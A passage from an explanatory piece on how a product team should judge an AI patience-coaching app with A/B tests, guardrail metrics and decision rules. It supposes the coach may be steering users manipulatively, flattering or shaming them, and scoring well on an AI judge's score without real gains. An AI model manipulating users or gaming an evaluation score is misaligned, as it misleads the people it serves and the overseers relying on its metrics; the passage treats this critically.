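Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the steering is manipulative. To judge that, someone has to read the coach's messages and check how it picks them.

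### What the product team should decide

The team should write down its decision rules before it sees any results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this. A new version has to improve a success metric without making any guardrail metric worse by more than a set margin. The experiment also has to pass quality checks, such as whether the groups are the planned sizes.

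For the patience app, the success metric should be acquaintances' ratings of users' patience. Guardrails could include ratings of users' candour and the share of users who quit. The trial has to rule out a fall in candour larger than the allowed margin. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, because a small trial would often miss one. Each added guardrail also gives a good version another chance to fail through bad luck, so a trial with more guardrails needs more users.

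If the results match the original table, the team should release the coach without the visible score, because acquaintances noticed just as much improvement in Group B as in Group A. The company should advertise the 3-point gain, which would place the average coached user above about 58% of uncoached ones, and stop using the judge's score to choose between versions. If the company keeps the visible score because users return more often to check it, it should admit that the score is there for engagement.

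If the patience users practise while being scored lasts after the scores are hidden, and acquaintances notice it, the team can show new users their scores for eight weeks and then hide them. This result would not support showing scores permanently, because the gain would have lasted without them. A follow-up trial could randomly assign users to four, eight or twelve weeks of scores to see how long they need them.

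If the results point to steering, the team shouldn't release the coach or train it further on the judge's score. It should remove the ready-made lines, give every group the same mix of messages and run the trial again. It should also remove any flattery or unwarranted shaming, even if these raise acquaintances' ratings.

The results may also be unclear. With 196 users per group, a 1.5-point gain in acquaintances' ratings would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6. The team should then run a larger trial or treat the coach as unproven. It shouldn't use the judge's score to decide, because Group A leads Group D on that score by the same 14 points at week 8 in all three tables.
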